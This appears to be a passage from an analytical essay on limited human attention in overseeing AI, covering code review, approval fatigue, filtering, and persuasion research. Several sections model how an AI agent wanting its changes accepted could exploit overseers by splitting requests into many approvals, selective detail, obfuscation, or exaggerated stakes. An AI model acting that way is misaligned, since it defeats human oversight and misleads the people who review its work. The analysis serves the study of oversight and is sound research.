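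If right and wrong answers have equally long explanations, length doesn't help predict whether an answer is right, and an optimal reader who knew this would ignore it. This is close to the test of bias described earlier, in which researchers change something that should make no difference. The priced-attention view can't explain the result by the effort of reading, because people did respond to the extra text, but in the wrong way.

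They may have had a reasonable but mistaken belief about what an explanation's length means. Suppose a reader thinks that 60% of right answers have long explanations, but only 40% of wrong ones do. If 70% of all answers are right, this reader will think an answer with a long explanation has a 78% chance of being right. The belief might hold for human experts, who rarely write a page about something they don't understand, but a language model can produce a page as easily as a sentence. If a mistaken belief is the cause, people should stop responding to length once they learn that it is uninformative. If they don't, salience is a better explanation.

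Stated confidence had a more useful effect. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's estimate of its accuracy, people's confidence came closer to that estimate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A phrase such as "I am not sure" takes almost no effort to read, so readers with little attention to spare can still use it, but it helps only if the model's estimate is informative. These experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap between people's confidence and the model's estimate may be larger or smaller with current models.

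Citations can mislead in the same way as length. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Readers can open a source to check whether it supports the claim, but seeing a citation without opening it is informative only if answers with citations are right more often than answers without them.

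People sometimes follow links when it is worthwhile, as many did in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, but a click does not show how much of the page they read.

### How developers check the work of software agents

None of these tasks is much like reviewing a large code change. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025. All used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews record what developers said they did, which may differ from what they actually did.

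Participants rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They put more effort into agreeing on a plan with the agent beforehand and reviewing the result. When reviewing, several judged the work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Checking the plan is much quicker than reading the code and can reveal that the agent misunderstood the request, but not that it made mistakes while carrying out a good plan.

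Participants also relied on test results. Suppose 5% of changes have flaws, and the tests catch three quarters of the flawed changes and pass all the sound ones. The overseer starts with 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the test results remove 0.19 bits. Few things an overseer could read in ten seconds would be as useful. But if the tests catch only a quarter of the flawed changes, the results remove just 0.06 bits. In both cases the overseer will usually see that every test has passed. Some participants recognised this. One said that people must take full responsibility for the tests, and that if the tests were good enough, nobody would need to read the code at all.

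Participants also commonly skimmed lists of functions, summaries of changes and the agent's stated reasons, and one asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these habits as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, and argue that developers aim for oversight that is good enough. Rational inattention theorists would similarly see these habits as a search for the most information per unit of effort.

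The developers also reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Before any code existed, some developers divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. This reduced the effort of reviewing, which the models discussed so far treat as fixed.

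Other habits are harder to defend. One participant gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and a developer who ignores what the agents have in common commits correlation neglect. Participants also tended to trust agents in areas that they themselves did not know well. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Someone who can't recognise flaws in code in a given language may read the whole change and learn almost nothing about whether it is sound.

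### Repeated requests for approval

Many agents also ask permission before they act, for example before they run a command or delete a file. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An optimal reader might do the same without being tired. In the accept-or-reject case solved earlier, with λ at 5, the overseer reads nothing when fewer than 3.5% of changes have flaws. Suppose the same payoffs apply to each request for permission. If an agent makes 20 requests in a session and one is harmful, the rate is 5% and the overseer has reason to read. If it divides the same work into 100 requests, still with one harmful, the rate falls to 1% and the overseer approves them all without reading. Asking more often can therefore reduce the chance that anyone notices the harmful request.

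Fatigue also implies that each bit of information takes more effort to process as the session goes on. Researchers could separate the effect of fatigue from that of the low rate of harmful requests by planting such requests at the same known rate early and late in a session. If people caught fewer of the late ones, the low rate alone could not explain the difference.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee it. In the model, reading less now would raise λ later. An overseer who considers only the current change would ignore this effect, and might sensibly skip one review after another until they could no longer do one properly. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews described an early form of this problem. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because an agent, rather than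 the participant, had written the code.

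## What an adviser who shares the reader's aims should show

An agent that sends a hundred requests for approval, or eight hundred lines of code with a long description, leaves the overseer to work out what to read. It could instead show only the few requests or lines that matter most. Herbert Simon hoped for "intelligent information-filtering systems" of this kind. But a filter can hide something the reader needed, even when the adviser wants the reader to decide well. Economists have found that when such an adviser should filter depends on what limits the reader's attention.

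### The case for showing everything

In the fixed-capacity model, extra material doesn't harm the reader. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) shows that full disclosure is therefore always best for this reader, however many states there are.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management* that when there are only two states, full disclosure is best whatever the decision and the payoffs. This holds even though a reader for whom each bit of information takes the same effort might stop sooner than the adviser would like. With two states, all relevant information helps the reader tell one from the other, so withholding some of it cannot direct the reader's attention to anything more useful.

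Full disclosure also suits readers with different stakes. The overseer who loses 9 from accepting flawed work should accept a change when the probability of a flaw is below 10%. An overseer who would lose 24 should accept only below 4%. If an AI puts the probability at 7%, both can use that number to decide, but a bare "accept" would mislead the more cautious one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes this case for AI systems that report accurate probabilities and leave the choice to the user. Gans adds that a ready-made recommendation can serve the user better when turning a probability into a decision takes enough effort.

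### Three states and a student with limited patience

With more than two states, a reader chooses which distinctions to learn as well as how much to learn, and may choose distinctions that the adviser thinks less important. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) works out what the adviser should do in that case. Its example is a teacher who cares about a student's exam results but not the student's effort, and so cares about the gross payoff rather than the net payoff, which is the gross payoff minus effort.

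Each exam question is a statement that is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the error. The attention cost is κ times the squared distance between the student's prior and posterior probabilities. This cost is posterior-separable and simpler to work with than Shannon's. The teacher decides what the lessons will reveal, and the student decides how much of that to learn.

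Take two messages that would leave the student with probabilities $\nu$ and $\nu'$. The student is willing to learn the difference between them if

$$|E_\nu[\theta]-E_{\nu'}[\theta]|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\kappa}\;\lVert\nu-\nu'\rVert$$

where $\theta$ is the correct answer. The left side is how far the student's answer moves, which Lipnowski and colleagues call the *choice distance*. The right side, the *psychological distance*, is how far the student's beliefs move, scaled by the price of attention. A distinction is worth learning only if it changes the answer enough. If every pair of neighbouring messages passes this test, the student will pay full attention to all of them.

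Suppose the three kinds of statement are equally common and the teacher reveals everything. The answer moves by 1 and the beliefs move by √2 between "certainly uncertain" and "certainly true", so the student will learn the difference only if κ is at most 0.5. The answer moves by 2 between "certainly false" and "certainly true", and that difference is worth learning until κ reaches 2. At κ = 0.6, the student will therefore learn to separate true statements from false ones but won't pick out the uncertain ones, even though the teacher reveals them. The student answers ⅔ or −⅔ to every statement, with an average squared error of 0.222.

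The teacher can do better by *downplaying*, which here means labelling about 7% of the true and false statements as uncertain. A statement labelled "uncertain" is then uncertain only 88% of the time. The student still answers 0 to it, so the choice distance to "true" is still 1, but the student's beliefs after seeing the two labels are slightly closer together, and the distinction narrowly passes the test. The student now learns all three labels and errs only on the mislabelled statements, so the average squared error falls to 0.045.

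When attention takes more effort, the adviser should exaggerate by giving uncertain statements one of the extreme labels. This leads to smaller but more frequent errors than downplaying does.

| Price of attention (κ) | Best rule for the teacher | Error with full disclosure | Error with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Reveal everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Label 7% of true and false statements "uncertain" | 0.222 | 0.045 |
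| 0.8 | Label 21% of them "uncertain" | 0.222 | 0.138 |
| 1 | Label all uncertain statements "true" | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 1.75 | Label 83% of uncertain statements "true" and 17% "false" | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An AI that sorts the claims in a report into supported, contradicted and unresolved faces the same problem if its reader tends to ignore the unresolved ones. But the remedy depends on estimating κ accurately. If the teacher assumes κ is 0.6 when it is really 0.8, the student still won't learn all three labels, and the error rises to 0.280, worse than with full disclosure. The student must also know the rule, because otherwise the labels would be false, and must have no way to look up the original answers. The results can be different when readers can also investigate for themselves, as in Chen and colleagues' treatment example.

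### Definite advice in clear cases, detail in close ones

In the teacher's problem, the student pays for learning about the statements. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, assume instead that the reader pays for taking in the adviser's message. The reader either acts or does not. Acting yields a payoff $s$, which may be positive or negative, and not acting yields 0. The adviser knows $s$ and fixes a rule for turning it into a message $X$. The reader then forms an impression $M$ of the message, at a cost proportional to the mutual information between the two:

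$$I(X;M)=I(s;M)+I(X;M\mid s)$$

The first term is what the reader learns about the payoff, and the second is the attention the reader gives to features of the message unrelated to the payoff.

When the adviser and reader want the same decisions, the best rule is to group high-stakes cases with medium-stakes ones and give full detail about low-stakes ones. In Bloedel's summary, *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, the adviser makes a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the reader study the details.

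To see why, suppose that accepting a code change is worth 6, 2, 0.5, −0.5, −2 or −6, that all six values are equally common, and that λ is 1 per nat. Under the weighted logit rule, the odds of a right decision are then $e^{|x|}$, where $x$ is the average value of the changes that share a message. Perfect decisions would give a gross payoff of 1.42.

| What the AI reports | Mistakes when 0.5 is at stake | When 2 is at stake | When 6 is at stake | Attention (nats) | Gross payoff | Net payoff |
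|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 38% | 12% | 0.2% | 0.34 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| The exact value if 0.5 is at stake, otherwise "accept" or "reject" | 38% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.41 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| Only "accept" or "reject" | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.48 | 1.26 | 0.78 |

If the AI reports exact values, the overseer is careless about changes with 2 at stake. If it instead reports "reject" both for these changes and for the worst ones, the overseer reads the verdict carefully because a loss of 6 might be at stake. Giving only a recommendation for every change is the worst of these three ways to report. It spreads the overseer's attention over trivial cases too, and the overseer sometimes fails to follow the recommendation even in important cases.

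In the model, a reader can misread even a one-word verdict. This assumption is plausible for one alert among hundreds, but not for a single verdict at the top of a page. If the reader could take in the word "reject" without effort, it would be best to show only the recommendation.

The two models also differ on how to help a reader under more pressure. The teacher reveals everything when attention takes little effort and starts to distort the information when it takes more. Bloedel and Segal find that messages should generally be more informative when attention takes more effort. In the code example, if λ rises to 3, merging the changes with 2 and 6 at stake would raise the average loss from mistakes on them from 0.70 to 0.83, so the AI should report their exact values.

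Which measure of attention is more realistic depends on what the reader is doing. Lipnowski and colleagues suggest that theirs fits someone who processes available data, while Bloedel and Segal's fits someone who deciphers a direct communication. An overseer who searches test logs is closer to the student, and one who reads the agent's summary is closer to Bloedel and Segal's reader. The difference matters for downplaying because the teacher mislabels statements at random, and a reader who needs attention to absorb the messages themselves would have to spend some on that randomness too.

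### The temptation to exaggerate

These results assume that the adviser commits to a rule before seeing the case. Without that commitment, even an adviser who shares the reader's aims has a reason to break the rule, because it wants every decision to be right but doesn't bear the effort of reading. When 2 is at stake, reporting 6 would make the overseer more careful, so the adviser is tempted to report 6 every time. The overseer learns to expect this and stops believing the numbers.

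Bloedel and Segal show that in the end the adviser can convey at most whether the payoff is positive or negative. In the example, this leaves only "accept" or "reject", the worst row of the table. The same problem arises when an inbox is full of messages marked urgent. One way for an AI system to commit is to use a fixed labelling rule that others can test, provided nobody retunes it whenever users seem inattentive.

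### Displays for decisions against the clock

Engineers faced this problem in practice long before economists modelled it. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes displays for the NASA flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If something went wrong during an engine burn, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The older screens were crowded with readings.

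Horvitz and Barry measure the value of adding information $e$ to a display that already shows $E$:

$$\text{value of }e=\text{eu}[A(E+e)]-\text{eu}[A(E)]$$

Here $A(E)$ is the action an expert would take after seeing only $E$, and eu is the expected payoff of that action given all the data the computer has. If the extra information wouldn't change the action, its value is zero. A fuller version subtracts the harm caused by the delay while the engineer reads.

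For example, suppose the engineer would continue a burn based on the display, but all the data together imply a 30% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 100. Stopping causes a loss of 10. A further reading that persuades the engineer to stop is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. If each second of delay causes a loss of 1 and the reading takes five seconds to absorb, its net value is 15. If it comes as part of a screen that takes 25 seconds to absorb, the net value is −5, and the computer should leave that screen out.

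The engineer must look at a reading to find out that it is irrelevant, so even ignoring it takes attention. Hiding irrelevant readings can therefore help even an expert who has the same aims as the display's designers. In the economic models, by contrast, readers skip whatever they don't need without looking at it first.

The NASA system, Vista, enlarged the panel for whichever subsystem seemed to have a problem but kept every panel in the same place. It also ranked possible faults by probability, and engineers could call up any other data by hand. For a later version, Horvitz and Barry developed a more cautious method that highlights the most valuable readings in colour and hides nothing. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in decisions.

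### Choosing what to highlight

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, ask which facts an algorithm should highlight when a reader can inspect only a few. They find large gains from choosing different facts for each case. Suppose an AI runs many independent checks, 10% of them fail, and it can show 5% of the results. If it always shows the same checks, the reader's average squared error about a result falls only from 0.090 to 0.086. If it shows failures, which are the surprising results, the error falls to 0.050, even for a *naive* reader who infers nothing from what the AI left out. For a *sophisticated* reader, who realises that the remaining checks are now more likely to have passed, the error falls to 0.045.

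A true fact can also mislead a naive reader. Suppose at most one of two modules is faulty, and the three possibilities are equally likely. If both are sound and the AI reports only that the first is sound, the reader's probability of a fault in the second rises from a third to a half, so it would have been better to report nothing.

Guo and Spiess also simulated a naive reader who estimated the values of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. The reader's estimates were better with ten well-chosen features per home than with all 43. An algorithm chose the features using each home's value, which real advisers often don't know, so it could pick the ones that would lead the reader towards that value.

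Evidence from real people is more mixed. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) trains a system to show supporting information only when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds a threshold. On standard datasets, the system did better than showing everything or nothing. In two user studies, it could also do better than letting people choose when to see the information, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people follow information less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

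### How many options to offer and how many questions to ask

When it is unclear exactly what a user wants, an AI can offer several options or ask for more detail. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this choice for an AI shopping assistant. Describing their tastes takes the user effort in proportion to the information conveyed, and searching a list of $n$ items takes effort in proportion to $\log n$. The assistant draws its suggestions at random from the products it estimates the user might like best.

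Unless describing preferences takes too much effort, the user should describe them partially and then search a list that covers what the description left open. The list should grow exponentially with the number of features that matter to the user. In an example with 15 features, the best length is 15 items. If the assistant can instead lean towards the stated preferences by the best amount, the user should rely entirely on describing or entirely on searching, whichever takes less effort per unit of information.

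If search effort grows with the logarithm of a list's length, longer lists are favoured, because going from 15 items to 30 takes no more effort than going from one to two. That assumption might fit someone who can sort products by price. An engineer comparing 30 proposed repairs has to read each one, so the list should be much shorter.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tests an *interruption budget*, a cap on the number of optional questions a model can ask per task. Eight language models did customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was unnecessary. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.8 questions and scored 49.4 out of 100.

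| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The models kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but they would have earned much of it without asking anything. A single question preserved only half of what asking added. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a cap benefits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced that demand by only 16%.

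The content of a model's questions matters as much as their number. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Two people who compared conversations with equal numbers of questions usually found the ones with less worthwhile questions more tiring. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%.

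The budgets did not cover confirmations that the service's rules required, so these results don't justify capping an agent's requests for permission to take risky actions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that an AI's silence saves effort for people who consider themselves experts, but not necessarily for people who rely on the AI for help with unfamiliar problems.

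### Is filtering paternalistic?

In both economic models, withholding information never raises the reader's net payoff, because a reader with the full report could always learn what the filtered version contains with no more attention. Of the three rules in the code example, the one with the highest gross payoff lowers the overseer's net payoff from 0.92 to 0.89. The adviser gets better decisions by making the overseer work harder than they would choose to. If the overseer is deciding only for themselves, this is paternalism.

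The charge of paternalism is weaker when the decision affects others, such as customers who might pay twice, or when the reader has asked the adviser to filter what it shows. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that AI systems may restrict people for their own good if those people set up the restriction themselves and it is limited in extent and duration. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to report only failed tests until a release is finished.

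Defenders of filtering reply that no reader can absorb everything, so a reader shown eight hundred lines will skim and choose what to read anyway. This reply is stronger when the reader can't easily find what matters. In the economic models, readers go straight to the most useful facts, so their own selection gives them the best net payoff. The flight engineers couldn't do that, and neither can someone looking for one bad line in a large code change. A good filter can improve their decisions and save them effort.

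A common compromise is to filter but let the reader see the rest on request. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), which acknowledges the worry about paternalism, recommends interfaces that let users inspect the evidence behind a claim. This keeps the benefit of a display like Vista, which comes from saving time. But it would undo the teacher's scheme, because a student with access to the original answer key would go back to learning only the difference between true and false. Filtering that works by limiting what readers can learn is therefore the hardest kind to combine with openness.

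Filtering is also hard to check. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that people who rely on information selected by AI may find it nearly impossible to recognise when the selection has gone wrong. Guo and Spiess propose having the AI select existing facts instead of writing a summary, because a reader can verify each fact. But the reader still can't tell from those facts what the AI left out.

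Someone with more time than the overseer's five minutes could check a random sample of the items the AI chose not to show. If 2% of those items would have changed a decision, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The company needs to keep the items so that someone can check them.

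## How an adviser with other aims can profit from inattention

The advisers in the previous section wanted the reader to decide well, but others have different aims. A shop wants a sale, the owner of a website funded by advertising wants visitors to stay, and the developer of an AI agent might charge for each change that customers accept. Economists have worked out what such an adviser could gain from a reader with limited attention, even if everything the adviser shows is true. Their models show only what is possible and are not evidence that any particular AI system behaves this way.

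### True details that lead to mistakes

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the adviser can also receive a bonus whenever the reader acts, whether or not acting is good for the reader, and the reader knows this. An adviser with such a bonus may do best to distract the reader with detail about cases where the two want different decisions. Bloedel's example is an online retailer that maximises revenue and shows details that make customers more likely to buy poor products by mistake.

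To see how this works, suppose an AI agent wants its code changes accepted whatever they are worth. Accepting a change is worth 2, 1, −2 or −6 to the overseer, all four values are equally common, and λ is 1 per nat. As in the earlier example of this model, the overseer needs attention to take in the AI's message, and the weighted logit rule gives these results:

| What the AI reports | Good changes accepted | Changes worth −2 accepted | Changes worth −6 accepted | All changes accepted | Gross payoff |
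|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of good changes, "reject" for bad ones | 70% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.6% | 0.532 |
| Exact value of every change | 72% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 38.1% | 0.526 |
| Only "accept" or "reject" | 72% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 36.6% | 0.520 |
| "Accept" for good changes, exact value of bad ones | 74% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 39.2% | 0.515 |

The first of the four rules leads to the best decisions, and the last gets the most changes accepted. As before, the overseer reads a plain "reject" carefully. An overseer who learns that only 2 is at stake takes less care and accepts eight times as many of those changes. The extra detail is accurate, but the overseer can see from it where carelessness matters less. The harm is small in this example, partly because the overseer knows the AI's rule and allows for it.

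### Making the work harder or easier to check

An adviser may also be able to change how much effort attention takes. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that sets λ for its customers, for instance by offering a free trial or burying the facts in irrelevant data. The firm chooses λ before it knows whether the product will suit the customer, so the customer can't infer this from its choice.

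The firm's best strategy depends on the customer's default, and the same is true for an AI agent that wants the overseer to accept its changes. The overseer gains 1 from sound work and loses 9 from flawed work. If 5% of changes have flaws, the overseer accepts by default, so reading can only lead to rejections. The agent does best if λ is above 7.3, because the overseer then accepts everything unread. If 15% have flaws, the overseer rejects by default. With λ at 5, the overseer would accept about a third of all changes, but if checking took no effort, they would accept every sound one, or 85% of the total. In this case, the agent does best by making its work as easy to check as possible.

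Sometimes the firm prefers checking to be somewhere between effortless and impossible. Suppose only 30% of changes are sound, but mistakes are easy to undo, so accepting a sound change gains 2 and accepting a flawed one loses only 1. The overseer accepts 30% of changes if checking is effortless and none if it is impossible. When λ is about 1.25, the overseer accepts 37% of changes, including 74% of the sound ones and 21% of the flawed ones.

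Linhares and Monte conclude that a consumer protection policy that reduces customers' losses from bad purchases can make it more profitable for a firm to keep them half informed, and that removing the policy can lead the firm to be more transparent. They also note that a legal duty to disclose does not guarantee a low λ, because a firm can add as much pointless material as it likes.

### Winning the reader's effort

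An adviser whose reader would say no by default must first get the reader to pay attention. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models this with a reader who chooses an effort $e$, the probability of seeing the adviser's message at all. If $\Delta$ is the expected gain from seeing the message, the reader solves

$$\max_{0\le e\le 1}\; e\,\Delta-\lambda k(e)$$

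where $k(e)$ describes how the burden grows with effort. The adviser wants the reader to act in every case, but a message that never helps the reader has a $\Delta$ of zero and gets no effort.

In a simplified version, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buying is worthwhile only above 0.6. The average is 0.5, so the reader won't buy without more information. If reading takes no effort, the seller can call everything above 0.2 "good". Products with that label have an average quality of 0.6, which is just enough for the reader to buy them. The seller then makes a sale 80% of the time, and the reader does no better on average than by never buying.

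If reading lowers the reader's payoff by 0.02, nobody will read that label, so the seller has to raise the cut-off to about 0.25, and sales fall to 75%. If it lowers the payoff by 0.07, the cut-off must rise to 0.46 and sales fall to 54%. Above 0.08, even full information isn't worth reading. Dall'Ara proves that a small amount of effort has this effect more generally. In several applications, the seller also does best by sending one message for all high-quality products and giving exact information about the rest.

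Limited attention gives some protection to readers who refuse advice by default, because the adviser has to offer them something worth reading. An adviser can take advantage of readers who accept by default even if they pay no attention to the advice.

### Keeping the reader for as long as possible

Some advisers care only about how long the reader stays, not what the reader decides. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) study a platform that releases information over time to a reader who can process only so much per minute, whose time has other uses, and who may leave at any moment. The platform has to provide useful material at some point, or the reader wouldn't start, but if it provided the most useful material at once, the reader would leave satisfied.

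A platform that wants to keep a reader's attention can send rare but decisive signals. Suppose a reader faces a yes-or-no question at even odds, and a right answer is worth 1. The reader can process 0.02 bits a minute on average, and each minute lowers their payoff by 0.01. The platform can give the reader a 2% chance of receiving the full answer each minute, and no information otherwise. The answer would raise the reader's payoff by 0.5, so each minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.01, which exactly offsets the loss from waiting. After forty minutes without an answer, the reader's prospects are the same as at the start, so they still have no reason to leave.

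The outcome depends on what the platform earns money from:

| Who controls the information | Average minutes spent | Minutes on useful information | Right answers | Net gain over guessing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 14 | 14 | 80% | 0.16 |
| A platform that profits from all attention | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| A platform that profits only from attention to unrelated material | 30 | 14 | 80% | 0 |

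A platform that profits from all attention makes the reader better informed than they would choose to be, and leaves them with more extreme beliefs. Hébert and Zhong compare this to the "rabbit holes" of recommendation algorithms. A platform that profits only from unrelated material, such as advertisements people click on, mixes it with just enough useful information to keep the reader there. In both cases the platform takes the whole benefit.

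An adviser who shares the reader's aims can be tempted to exaggerate and so have trouble keeping to its own rule. This platform doesn't have that trouble, because the reader's beliefs stay the same until the answer arrives, so a different plan never becomes more profitable. However, Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows the reader's preferences perfectly and controls everything the reader learns, which is not true of any real platform.

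### Experiments with needlessly complex reports

Readers could defend themselves by treating a needlessly complex report as bad news. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 10, and the seller can report it plainly or obscure it. If every seller obscured it, readers would assume the average, 5.5, so sellers with 6 or more would do better to report plainly. Readers would then assume that the rest average 3, so sellers with 4 and 5 would report plainly too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only sellers with a quality of 1 have nothing to gain by reporting plainly.

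In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested this with 294 participants over 30 rounds. In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 10, and another, the receiver, guessed it. The sender earned more for higher guesses, and the receiver earned more for more accurate ones. Senders could not lie, but they could show either the number itself or up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess, and fewer than 4% ran out of time. After every round, both learned the secret number and the guess.

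Unravelling did not happen. More than 72% of senders showed at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, and more than 72% showed five or fewer when it was 9 or 10. Receivers guessed too high by an average of 1.2 when the secret number was 1, and by 0.9 when it was 2. Senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if every receiver had known the truth. Receivers made smaller mistakes in later rounds but still guessed too high.

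Limited attention explains some of this. A receiver who adds up 20 numbers in a hurry will make errors, and a sensible receiver who is unsure of the total will guess too high when the secret number is low and too low when it is high. Those errors should roughly cancel out across all complex reports, but when reports contained 16 to 20 numbers, the guesses averaged 4.2 while the secret number averaged 3.6.

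Most participants knew that such reports usually meant a low number. When the researchers asked afterwards what number usually lay behind them, the average answer was 2.5, which was below the true average, and only 12.6% of participants guessed too high. Overconfidence was more common. About a third of those who took a short arithmetic test overestimated their score. Someone who adds up a long list and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders rarely obscure a 7, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum.

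Jin and colleagues also describe an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen in which hiding information makes more sense, even when receivers are rational. Senders could choose a hard display, which made receivers count red and blue balls to learn the state, and a majority did. But the sender's choice took effect only some of the time, so a hard display did not prove that the sender had something to hide. For example, suppose half the states are good and senders try to obscure only the bad ones, but get the opposite of what they chose 30% of the time. Then 30% of hard displays conceal a good state, so the receiver has a reason to count, and may reasonably stop before being sure.

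Buyers who can go elsewhere may do better. Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, found that buyers in experimental markets disliked complex products, so sellers found it hard to sustain complexity that added no value.

### Dense factual claims in AI persuasion

The closest evidence about AI comes from studies in which researchers told chatbots to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale. Models told to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than models told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

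Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of such claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation between models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

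In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) changed the amount of text directly. They compared AI models with elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it was more persuasive by 4.1 points. The difference fell to zero when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Because they changed both together, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

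These people may have been persuaded because they learned things they didn't know, which requires no inattention. The results don't establish that the AI overwhelms people's attention, because further claims still persuaded them, which wouldn't happen if they had reached a fixed limit on attention. Scientific American reports that in a related study, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which either explanation would predict.

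Limited attention matters if people accept claims that they would have rejected after checking. This is plausible because one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in one conversation, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The fall in accuracy is also consistent with this explanation. A cleaner test would give some people time and tools to check the claims, and see whether only the false claims lost their effect. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as they did with the length of explanations.

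The models in these two studies were instructed to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) instead audits everyday conversations and finds that language models persuade mostly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning, whereas people rely more on emotion and social pressure. This is a finding about style, and a model that aimed only to inform might write the same way. The next section discusses whether training on human ratings could teach a model to exploit inattention without anyone intending it.

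### Rival advisers and independent summaries

Competition can force advisers to disclose more. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) considers a doctor who must choose between two drugs and can study the evidence from either maker. The paper cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. If studying takes enough effort, the doctor will look closely at only one drug, prescribing it if the evidence is good and the other if it is bad. A maker who withholds evidence then gains nothing, because the doctor can learn just as much by studying the rival, so it is an equilibrium for both makers to provide all the information the doctor would want. When studying takes little or no effort, the doctor wants to study both drugs. One maker's evidence then no longer substitutes for the other's, and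 full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

Other models are less encouraging. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, shows that competing advisers can leave a reader knowing less by supplying more information than the reader can process. In *Obfuscation and Rational Inattention* (2024), two firms may settle on either clear, low prices or obscured, high ones. The second outcome disappears when customers can get information with little effort.

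For this reason, a summary by a reviewer with no stake in the outcome could help. If an AI agent describes its changes so badly that the overseer accepts them all unread, such a summary could lower λ enough for the overseer to start reading and catch most of the flaws. Rules about format can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Deversi and coauthors, requiring senders to be precise led fewer of them to disclose anything, but naive receivers were still better off.

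### When the reader does not know the adviser's aims

In most of these models, the reader knows the adviser's aims. An overseer often doesn't know an AI system's aims, which weakens some of the protections.

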